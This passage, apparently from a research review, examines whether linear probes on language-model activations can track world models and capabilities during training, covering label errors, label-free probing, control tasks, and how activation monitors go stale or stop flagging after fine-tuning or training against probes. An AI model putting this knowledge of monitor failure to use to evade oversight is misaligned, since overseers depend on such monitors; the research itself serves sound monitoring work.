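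### Records of an agent's environment

An agent working on a computer changes things that the computer can check. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) contrasts verification by running code with ambiguous judgements in natural language. For software, running code can supply the more demanding labels from the previous section, such as whether a test would fail if run now.

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) built labels this way from 22,714 runs on 1,231 programming tasks. Two open models worked on the tasks by reading files, editing code and running tests. After each of the 79,480 edits, the researchers saved that version of the program and evaluated it separately. They recorded whether it parsed or compiled, whether it passed the benchmark's whole test suite, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether any test that had passed at the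 start now failed. Each label applied to everything the agent wrote until its next edit.

Linear probes predicted whether the current program passed the whole test suite, with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for one model and 0.73 for the other. Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program after later edits. These probes stayed above chance up to about 25 steps ahead, which suggests that the activations carry some information about how the work will turn out.

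The dataset contains 22.4 million activation vectors but draws on only about 102,000 evaluations, including those of each program's starting version, or one for every 220 vectors. Many of those evaluations come from repeated attempts at the same task, so Silva and colleagues put all runs of a task in either the training data or the test data.

Records can also contain too few examples of one outcome. On one benchmark, more than 92% of program versions parsed, and the probes for whether a version parses stayed below an AUROC of 0.60. On the other, which covers more programming languages, between 52% and 57% of versions parsed, and the best probe reached 0.78. Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to the imbalance in the first benchmark. As models improve, broken programs become rarer, so a test set drawn from fresh runs would contain fewer of the failures needed to test a probe.

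A test suite checks only the cases someone wrote tests for, so a program can pass and still be wrong. A bigger gap is the lack of labels for what other people know and plan. In a staged attack on a computer network, the log can show which machines the attacker controls at every moment, but not whether the defender has noticed or what the defender plans to do next.

Researchers know the correct label for an agent's intention when they assigned that intention themselves. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the actions of agents that had to visit coloured locations in an order the researchers had chosen. Linear probes could identify the location an agent was heading for, with growing confidence as the agent moved. A developer could similarly script an exercise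 in which a simulated colleague receives some messages and misses others. This would test whether the model can track what a scripted colleague knows, which may be easier than tracking what a real one knows.

### Human and AI judgement

A judge has to label everything else, such as whether an experiment is well designed or whether a negotiator is bluffing, because there is no record to look up or test to run.

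Human labels can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The writers had stated their gender, so the correct answers were known. The annotators' labels were all logically consistent with one another, but only 60% were correct on the test examples, where guessing would give 50%. A language model got about 80% right. A developer with only the human labels would have counted many of the model's correct answers as errors.

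When experts disagree, a majority vote produces a label but does not establish which answer is correct. For one of their other tasks, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, Wen and colleagues defined the correct answer as the majority view of four people. That is reasonable for a matter of preference, but if three experts are wrong about a technical question and one is right, a correct probe reading will be scored as an error.

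An AI judge costs less than the available experts and can draw on more knowledge. But it may have been trained on much of the same text as the model under study, so it may make the same mistakes.

### How label errors move the score

Suppose that a probe's true accuracy is a, and that a share e of the binary test labels is wrong at random. The probe's answer matches the label if both are right or both are wrong:

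measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If the probe's true accuracy a is 0.95 and the label error rate e is 0.10, the measured accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. If the developer corrects most of the bad labels and e falls to 0.02, the measured accuracy rises to 0.931 + 0.001, or about 0.93, although the model has not changed. Anyone who improves the labels during a run therefore has to rescore the earlier checkpoints with the new labels.

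Random errors also make real improvements look smaller. The formula is equivalent to e + a(1 − 2e), so at e = 0.10 a true gain of ten points appears as a gain of eight.

A developer who knows the label error rate e can in principle recover the true accuracy a from the measured accuracy m, using a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e). But e is itself an estimate. If someone checks 200 labels and finds 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for e runs from about 6% to 14%. A measured accuracy of 0.86 is then compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between 0.91 and 1.00.

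Label errors matter more when the state is rare, as many dangerous states are. If 100 of 10,000 cases are truly positive and 2% of the labels are flipped at random, 98 true positives keep their label, but 198 negatives are now labelled positive. Two-thirds of the labelled positives are then wrong, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores only about 0.65 against these labels.

Unlike random labelling errors, errors that an AI labeller shares with the probed model may not lower a probe's score. Suppose the labeller is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 because it misses changes made by formatting scripts, and the probed model misses them too. A probe that reads the model's view perfectly scores 100%, although it is right in only 90 cases. If the errors were random but equally frequent, a perfect probe would score about 90%, and the shortfall would at least hint at a problem.

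More data doesn't help, because the same mistake recurs in every batch, and a second labeller trained on similar text may repeat it. The score can also fall as the model becomes more capable. If a later checkpoint learns to take formatting scripts into account, the output of a probe that reads its representation no longer matches 10 labels, and the score drops from 100% to 90%. No published work appears to measure how often AI labellers and probed models share errors in this way. The practical safeguard is to check a random sample of labels against something that doesn't depend on a language model, such as an actual test run.

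### Truth, text and belief

In the formatting example, a probe could target the true state of the program, the model's representation of that state, or the state described in the text. All three agree on most examples.

Suppose a colleague tells an agent that the login test passes. The true state is the result of running the test. The model's view is harder to observe, but its next action, such as carrying on with other work or looking for a fault, gives some evidence.

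| Case | Test, if run | Colleague's message | Model's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A merge broke the test and the model missed it | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A merge broke the test and the model noticed | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The model misread a harmless merge | Passes | Passes | Fails |

If the training set contains only ordinary cases and cases in which everything points to failure, the labels cannot determine which column the probe learns. In each of the other three rows, one column differs from the other two. To test whether the model can follow the program's state, a developer should take the labels from the first column and include many cases like the second and third rows. The probe can then score high only if the model detects what the message leaves out. Predicting the agent's next action requires labels for the last column, which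 no log supplies.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a model can represent a text faithfully while answering questions about it unfaithfully. When they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before their template texts, direct questions recovered the right set of facts in only 7% of cases, down from 100%, while the probes still recovered it in 98%. Their scenes are invented, however, so there are no facts apart from the text, and the experiment cannot show what the probes would read if the text were false. In a test of gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so a stereotype can apparently distort the representation as well as the answer.

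Asking the model what it believes can't provide correct labels, because the probe is meant to avoid relying on the model's answers. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, and that in many contexts we should expect a system to track the truth because doing so helps it achieve something else. This suggests looking for beliefs in tasks where a wrong belief has consequences, such as a repair that fails if the agent trusts an outdated message.

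### Probing without labels

For several years, researchers hoped to skip the labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which relies on a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). It subtracts the average activations of each group, to remove the difference between the two words themselves, and then trains a linear probe p to minimise

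[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the label-free probes were 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for their bias towards one option, and probes trained with labels were 83.7% accurate. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of the label-free probe stayed above 80%.

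Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features besides truth share this property. If h is any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, a probe can output h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The loss therefore does not favor truth over any other such feature, and which one the probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

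Their experiments confirmed this. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the label-free probes then detected perfectly which word had been added, but classified the reviews no better than chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, which is a column of the text in the terms of the table above.

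Later work has mostly refined the explanation of the method's failures. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before the search, and explains that the most prominent feature left after the usual subtraction still may not be knowledge. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the search with a calculation that also indicates how well a dataset isolates a single feature. Much of the inconsistency in the method's results comes from datasets that don't isolate one well.

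Wen and colleagues had a model label its own training examples. Their algorithm searches for labels that the model can each predict from all the others, subject to simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a sum cannot both be correct. With this method, the model reached about 80% on the blog posts, as high as with true labels. It did no better than chance when the experimenters defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because making labels consistent with each other would not lead a model to that definition. A further problem for world-model probes is that labels generated by a model contain all of its errors, so a probe trained on them can at best read what the model represents as true.

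*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far. It evaluated label-free methods, as well as probes trained on easy labelled questions and applied to hard ones, under conditions closer to real use. Some datasets contained a feature more prominent than truth. Some had almost no examples of one class, such as a dataset in which 99% of command sequences were harmless. Others mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method performed reliably under any of these conditions, and combining methods only partly helped. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, most methods detected the statements' political leaning instead.

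These experiments used finished models. During training, the most prominent feature in the activations could change, so a label-free probe refitted at each checkpoint might track the tone of a message early in the run and its accuracy later. The resulting curve could look smooth, and only a set of correctly labelled cases would show that the probe had switched from one to the other.

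## What a rising probe score does and does not show

A probe's accuracy can climb from 60% to 90% during a run without the network having begun to build a world model, even if the developer has picked the right variable and labelled every test case correctly. The probe may be computing the variable itself from other information in the network's activations, or picking up a cue in the text that has become easier to read from them. Even if the network does represent the variable, it may not use it, and using it may not make the network any better at the task.

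### Control tasks

A probe with many adjustable weights can learn a task from its training labels, using the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can get a random tag right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

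| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score similarly on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

Two sets of activations can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may arise because it makes each word's identity easier to read. Two checkpoints could differ in the same way, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would mistake better word recognition for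 progress on the target variable.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible control probe memorises a list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the same probes were applied to a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and selectivity can fall between checkpoints just because the later one makes words easier to recognise. A developer should plot both real-task and control accuracy over training, because selectivity alone doesn't show which one changed.

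For a world-model probe, the control should target the cue most likely to mislead it. If a coding agent's tests mostly fail early in a session and mostly pass near the end, a probe could predict the results quite well from the session's progress alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes separate internal states associated with success from those associated with failure, and success is more common at some positions than at others. One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, so position alone doesn't explain their performance.

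### Untrained networks and unfamiliar inputs

A developer can also run the same probe on a network with random weights as a baseline, and it often scores surprisingly high. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains that a wide random network computes many different functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth quantity. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from a random network with only about 100 hidden units.

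They also tested DINOv3, a vision network, on computer-drawn scenes with known positions for four people and two animals. Linear probes explained 88% of the variance in these positions on the trained network and 33% on an untrained copy. But the untrained figure rose to 66% when they tuned the probe's penalty on large weights instead of fixing it in advance. An untrained baseline is fair only if the developer fits its probe as carefully as the one on the trained network.

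To find out more about the network, Kutluozen and colleagues turned the probe around and predicted the activations f from the known facts z:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖².

Here W and μ are the best-fitting linear map and constant, and E is the average over inputs. A high value means that the chosen facts account for most of the variation in the activations. In the simulation, an ordinary probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from both a random network and a trained one, each with 1,024 hidden units. The reverse score was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.78 for the trained one, and it rose to 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. On DINOv3, the reverse score rose from 0.02 before training to 0.18 after. Training had added structure related to the positions, but a linear map from the positions still left most of the variation in the activations unexplained.

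That is a reason to doubt that a network organises its activations around the probed variable. It is a weaker objection to monitoring, because a general-purpose network has to represent far more than twelve coordinates. The reverse score would also be a poor indicator of capability, since it fell from 0.257 to 0.169 between the smallest DINOv3 model and the largest, while the ordinary score rose from 0.855 to 0.914.

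A third check is to hold out a whole kind of input. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same scenes in two visual styles, trained probes on one and tested them on the other. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 on the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 on the untrained one. The trained network's lead stayed at about 0.4, which suggests that its directions for position are partly independent of how a scene looks. In text, a developer could hold out a programming language, a type of project or a way of phrasing the facts. If the score rises on familiar inputs but stays flat on the held-out kind, the probe probably relies on a cue specific to the familiar ones.

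Kutluozen and colleagues tested only vision networks, but they expect their tests to apply unchanged to language models.

### Lagged Coupling

A variable can pass all these checks even if the network doesn't use it. The Othello experiments tested for use only in a fully trained network. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) ran such tests throughout training.

The study covers six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and the end of training at step 143,000. It uses four families of simple tasks in which the model has to favour one answer. One family tests only the contrast between answer formats, and the others add distracting cues, a learned expectation that conflicts with the answer, or related but wrong material. Xun took three measurements for each of the 192 combinations of model size, checkpoint and task family.

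The first measurement is the AUROC of a linear probe that reads the target variable at one layer. The second is the AUROC for separating the two classes by the model's own output margin, which is its score for the designated answer minus the highest score of any other token. Chance is 0.5 for both.

The last measurement tests use. Xun added the probe's direction **ŵ**, scaled to length 1, to the activations at the probed layer:

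**a** ← **a** + λ**ŵ**,

where λ is the strength of the edit. If e is the average change in the answer margin, and random directions of the same length produce changes with mean μ and standard deviation s, then z = (e − μ) / s. A value between −2 and 2 means that the edit did no more than a random one.

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. The output caught up much later, as the table shows for the four sizes with complete results.

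| Output AUROC at step | 1,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.665 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.968 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.896 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.815 | 0.909 |

When results were averaged over the task families, the edit was indistinguishable from a random one in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all at step 1,000 or 2,000, it pushed the answer the wrong way. The only significant success, in the 12-billion-weight model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 48.

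The data in Xun's paper are less encouraging for tracking a probe score over time than Xun's conclusion that probes are viable early-warning sensors, even though their directions make poor controls. A score that reaches its ceiling at the first measurement can't rise, so it gives no warning. At step 1,000, the probe read the variable almost perfectly both in Pythia-12B, whose output AUROC eventually reached 0.909, and in Pythia-1B, whose output AUROC ended at 0.711. An alarm based on this score would have gone off for both models. For Pythia-12B, it would have gone off 142,000 steps before the output AUROC passed 0.9.

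A measure that could vary more might have done better. Xun also recorded the typical size of the activations' component along the probe direction. Between the first and last checkpoints, it grew 47-fold, 38-fold and 57-fold in the three larger models in the table, but only 3-fold in Pythia-1B, which had the weakest answers. However, this pattern comes from only four models and was noticed after the fact, and activations can grow during training for unrelated reasons.

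The study's variables are much simpler than a board position or the state of a test suite, which may be why they were readable so early. Its earliest checkpoint is step 1,000, so it doesn't show what the probe would have scored on the untrained network. Some of that 0.99 may come from information that random weights would also have passed on.

The steering result is also less conclusive than "43 of 48" suggests. Xun changed the activations at a single layer, whereas the Othello experiments repeated their edits at several layers, which gave later layers less chance to restore the original value. Xun also kept the length of the edit fixed, so its relative size changed during training. In Pythia-12B, an edit of length 1 was 26 times the typical component along the probe direction at step 1,000, but less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that stronger edits made no difference in the null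 cases. But the measurement noise in the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033) exceeded the largest effect in the study (0.016), so a null result in those models may mean only that the method could not detect the effect.

Xun had fixed the analysis in advance, and the results were indeterminate for both main hypotheses, which concerned when control would emerge and how this would depend on model size. A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2 found the same order of events with smaller effects. The study's rules capped the verdict at "weak" because there were fewer than three sizes.

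### Information the model has but does not report

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay in the much larger training run of OLMo 3 32B. They gave the model nine numbered sentences and disturbed its activations on one of them by adding a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the disturbed sentence from the activations at the last token, and asked the model to identify it too. Chance accuracy was 11.1% for both.

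| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | – |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe on the untrained network scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels, so the random weights already carried some information about the location. Within the first 0.2% of pretraining, the location became easier to read than it was in the untrained network. After that, the probe's score barely changed while the accuracy of the model's answers rose from chance to nearly 90%.

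The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model answered without any. A model this early in training may also fail because it cannot yet follow a question and answer in the required form, regardless of what its activations contain. The size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed the released model at layer 6 instead of layer 0, it answered correctly only 37.7% of the time. They chose layer 0 for the main comparison after seeing results from a range of settings. The variable is also an artificial disturbance, which differs from a fact that the model works out from its input.

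Both studies suggest that simple information can become readable very early, long before the model's answers reflect it. Neither shows a probe score rising gradually as the model approaches a capability, which a monitor would need.

### Whether better world models solve more puzzles

The best evidence that probe scores and performance rise together comes from *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025), which trained small transformers to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's Cubes. The input lists the colours of a scrambled cube, and the network has to produce the moves that solve it. The colours after each move never appear in the text, so the network has to track them itself.

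Some networks learned only from optimal solutions. Others also learned to predict the colours of every square after random moves, either beforehand or at the same time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded attempts that solved the cube. The table gives the share of 3×3×3 test cubes solved, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Half the solutions | All the solutions | Half, then reinforcement learning |
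|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Colour training made the cube's state easier for linear probes to read, and the networks also relied more on their representation of that state. When the experimenters replaced the represented cube with a different one, these networks more often chose a move that suited the new cube.

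Gupta and colleagues then trained 41 networks for each cube size, varying only the amount of colour training. Probe accuracy correlated with the improvement from reinforcement learning at 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the large one. Excluding the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. On the small cube, reinforcement learning barely helped networks with probe accuracy below about 0.75. With no colour training, the share of cubes solved stayed at 0.01% after reinforcement learning, while the best network's share rose from 12.9% to 37.7%.

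The results for the large cube are less encouraging. The network without any colour training improved by 6.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.1 points of the network with the most. Gupta and colleagues attribute the 6.4-point gain to easy cubes that the weak network had not yet learned to solve. Probe accuracy predicted performance after reinforcement learning much better than it predicted the gains, with a correlation of 0.98. But it also correlated at 0.96 with performance before reinforcement learning, so a developer could have learned nearly as much by testing the networks on cubes.

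The probe score and the solver's performance may also rise together without one causing the other, because more colour training raises both and might improve the solver in ways the probe does not measure. When a fixed amount of data was split between colour training and solution training, performance peaked with about an eighth of the data used for colours and fell beyond that. Developers of frontier models also don't usually train them on the labels that a probe will later predict, so the link between probe score and performance may be weaker in those models.

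### Better prediction and worse control

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a component that predicts the results of actions, and a planner can use it to choose what to do. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) trained a world model on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently. A planner simulated many 25-step sequences of actions and took the first action of the best one. The paper tested the planner in the real game at 100 checkpoints.

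In the first run analysed, the average score over neighbouring checkpoints peaked at 153 points around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the model's prediction error on held-out data kept falling. The score also collapsed in five of eight later runs. With the same settings and random seed, it collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. Among five runs compared directly, the one with the worst prediction error late in training had the best landing score.

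They looked for a warning sign of the collapse that could be measured without playing the game. They took 27 measurements, summarised how each changed over training in four ways, and tested the 108 candidates on 17 runs. None predicted the collapse better than the best of 108 candidates could by chance. The best candidate's correlation with the outcome was 0.82 on those runs but close to zero on 12 new ones.

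The first versions of the paper reached the opposite conclusion. They proposed a single measure, the share of the reward predictor's sensitivity that lies along internal directions visible in future observations, and reported that it tracked performance. The reported correlation of −0.71 came from one run. On other runs it ranged up to +0.79, and the researchers withdrew the claim. They also set an alarm rule using 19 runs and applied it to 12 later ones, where it caught two collapses, missed six and raised one false alarm.

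Their explanation is that every offline measurement used situations from the recorded games, or short predictions starting from them, whereas the collapse arose over hundreds of steps in situations the planner had created. The model also failed to predict the events that mattered most. A crash deducts 100 points, but 25 steps before a crash the model predicted a loss of only 7 to 10.

This small game-playing system is very different from a language model, and prediction error is not a probe score. But a developer who scores a probe on a fixed set of transcripts would miss the same problem. The probe may keep getting better at reading the state of a software project in those transcripts while the agent's own mistakes lead it into states that the transcripts don't contain.

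### Good predictions from the wrong model

A network can also predict its training data almost perfectly without the world model that researchers expect. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of planetary positions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's laws, but its predictions were poor. They searched for a formula that described the predicted forces and found a different nonsensical law for each of five sets of solar systems. A comparison model given the planets' masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

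This test measures how a network extends a small amount of new training to other inputs. If the network relies on a world model, it should treat two histories alike when they lead to the same state, and be able to treat them differently when they don't. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks repeatedly on random labels that depended only on the state, then scored both properties, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the untrained network scored 0.84. The trained network tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, which its training had not required it to tell apart.

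This does not contradict the earlier editing experiments, which showed that Othello-GPT uses the board for the task it learned. Vafa and colleagues show that such networks may not use the full board when they learn something new, such as judging which player has more discs. Networks that scored better on the researchers' test also did better on new tasks of this kind. This matters in a frontier run because post-training teaches new tasks to a pretrained model. A probe at the end of pretraining can show that the board is readable without showing whether the model will use it in post-training.

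The failure in the solar-system experiment depended on the set-up. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of it to the division of the planets' coordinates into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens were neighbours in space. A linear probe on the network's token representations recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise for computing distances and forces. With continuous coordinates and some noise added in training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When Liu and colleagues also restricted it to the most recent positions, it represented Newtonian forces instead. A developer who probed only for forces would have found nothing in the ellipse-fitting network, even though it could predict orbits well.

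### When the behavioural test is at fault

All these comparisons use a test of behaviour as the standard for judging the probe, and that test can also be wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that networks that did well on existing tests of world models in games, logic puzzles and navigation were much less coherent on stricter ones. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* replies that a poor result does not prove the world model is missing, and that anyone who claims it is should either examine the network's internals or argue that the test fully brings out what the network can do.

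Smolyanskiy and Shock also trained a network to imitate the human pilots in LunarLander. It averaged 186 points when it sampled actions from its predicted probabilities, but −190 when it always took the most probable action. The pilots had fired the main engine in short bursts, which the network had learned as a probability of firing at each step. Always taking the most probable action could turn those bursts into continuous thrust. A developer who tried only the second method would have concluded that the network could not land.

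If a probe improves in March and a test score improves in May, the capability may have developed slowly over those two months, or the test may have failed to detect it in March. A developer measuring lead time can check by fine-tuning a copy of the March checkpoint on a few hundred labelled examples, as many as the probe had, and rerunning the test. If the copy passes, the capability was already easy to elicit in March, and the two months should not count as lead time.

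## Repeating the measurement on hundreds of checkpoints

A developer can track a variable through training by fitting a probe at one checkpoint and applying it unchanged to later ones, or by fitting a new probe at each checkpoint. A frozen probe takes little compute, but its score can fall even when the network still represents the variable, because the network may now represent it along a different direction. Refitting the probe accounts for that change but requires labelled examples and another round of fitting at every checkpoint.

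### How a frozen probe goes stale

Suppose a network represents the colour of a disc along one direction in its activations, and a probe has learned that direction. If further training rotates the representation by an angle θ, the frozen probe picks up only cos θ of the original signal, which is half at 60° and nothing at 90°. A new probe trained on the later checkpoint would score as well as the old one originally did. Training can also shift all the activations by the same amount. The frozen probe then still ranks black discs above white ones, so its AUROC stays the same, but its accuracy can fall sharply because its outputs may all land on one side of the threshold.

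*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports both effects. During fine-tuning, the direction of retrained probes for harmful text rotated by up to about 90° from that of the original probe. The frozen probe's average output fell for both harmful and harmless answers until the probe flagged nothing, although the two kinds of answer remained separable. This is an extreme case, because the training objective included the output of a probe.

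Ordinary training has milder effects. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed an open model with 7 billion weights through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The test texts pair several names with tasks, add distracting words and then ask for one name's task. A linear probe predicts that task from the activations at the end of the question. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe fitted to the starting model and then frozen, but only to 0.792 for a probe refitted at each checkpoint, so refitting removed about half of the drop. The rest may have occurred because the model lost information or because a linear probe could no longer read it as well, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these.

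Probes can quickly stop working as a model's weights change. In experiments on small models, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes on two finished chat models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, and rescored the probes after 12 kinds of update, for 2,520 comparisons in all. AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases when the weights were stored with fewer bits, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method.

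The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had such a drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. A developer who checks one frozen probe and finds that it still works has therefore learned little about the other 199.

### Repairing a probe without labels

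Dingeto repaired stale probes without any new labels. The method feeds the same texts to the old checkpoint and the new one, then finds a matrix A and a vector c that convert the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible, by minimising

Σₓ ‖A a_t(x) + c − a₀(x)‖²,

where a₀(x) and a_t(x) are the two checkpoints' activations on text x. The frozen probe, with weights **w** and constant b, then reads the converted activations:

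**w** · (A a_t + c) + b = (Aᵀ**w**) · a_t + (**w** · c + b).

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new checkpoint, so the repair is no more flexible than a refitted probe. The repair restored performance in all nine of Dingeto's cases, whereas a pure rotation recovered only about half of what the probes had lost. In a targeted test, Duan's label-free realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

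These results make the repair attractive for maintaining a reading that already worked on an old checkpoint. The repair is much less useful for detecting something the model has only since learned to represent, because the converted activations approximate what the old checkpoint represented. If that checkpoint did not represent which tests would now fail, there is no reading to restore. If its representation did not reflect the changes made by a formatting script, the repaired probe will tend to miss those changes even after the model has learned to take them into account.

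Nobody can fit a good probe for a variable that the network doesn't yet represent, so a developer who wants to see a representation form has to refit the probe rather than rely on any frozen one.

### What refitting leaves unsolved

A refitted probe may measure one thing early in training and another later, even if its labels never change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to detect truth in simple statements about which country a city is in, then applied them to negated statements. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes scored false negated statements above true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, probes trained on the same simple statements ranked the negated ones correctly.

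The early probes had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, and the later ones something closer to whether the statement is true. Both give the same answer on simple statements, so accuracy on those statements could not have revealed the change. A developer can detect it by scoring every checkpoint on a fixed set of cases where the two answers differ, such as the negated statements here.

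The choice of layer creates another difficulty. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that in Pythia-1.4B, the gap in accuracy between the best layer's probe and the final layer's widened throughout pretraining and ended at 0.317. A developer who tracked only the final layer would have underestimated the improvement. But picking the best of 100 layers at every checkpoint inflates the curve, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their older plots because they had selected its layer by test accuracy. It is safer to choose the layer using separate data, or to follow a few fixed layers throughout.

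Long runs also need careful records. Ravulapalli and Chadha cannot verify how their own OLMo 2 summary scores were computed, because the program that produced them is missing from the release. They also left out Pythia-2.8B because some of its public checkpoints have duplicate weights. A curve through duplicates would show a false plateau. Comparing hashes of the weight files before probing takes seconds and prevents this.

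At each new checkpoint, the developer can refit the probe and also apply the previous checkpoint's probe unchanged. The gap between the two scores indicates how far the representation moved between the two checkpoints. If the gap stays small for many checkpoints, the developer can refit less often.

### What changes from one training stage to the next

How well a frozen probe transfers depends on which tokens it reads. Laubrock tested probes that distinguish human-written from AI-written German texts, moving them between the base and post-trained versions of six models. Laubrock scored the probes by d′, the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations (0 is chance, and 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76). The move lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average when the probe read the tokens of the text itself. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its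 answer, d′ fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers.

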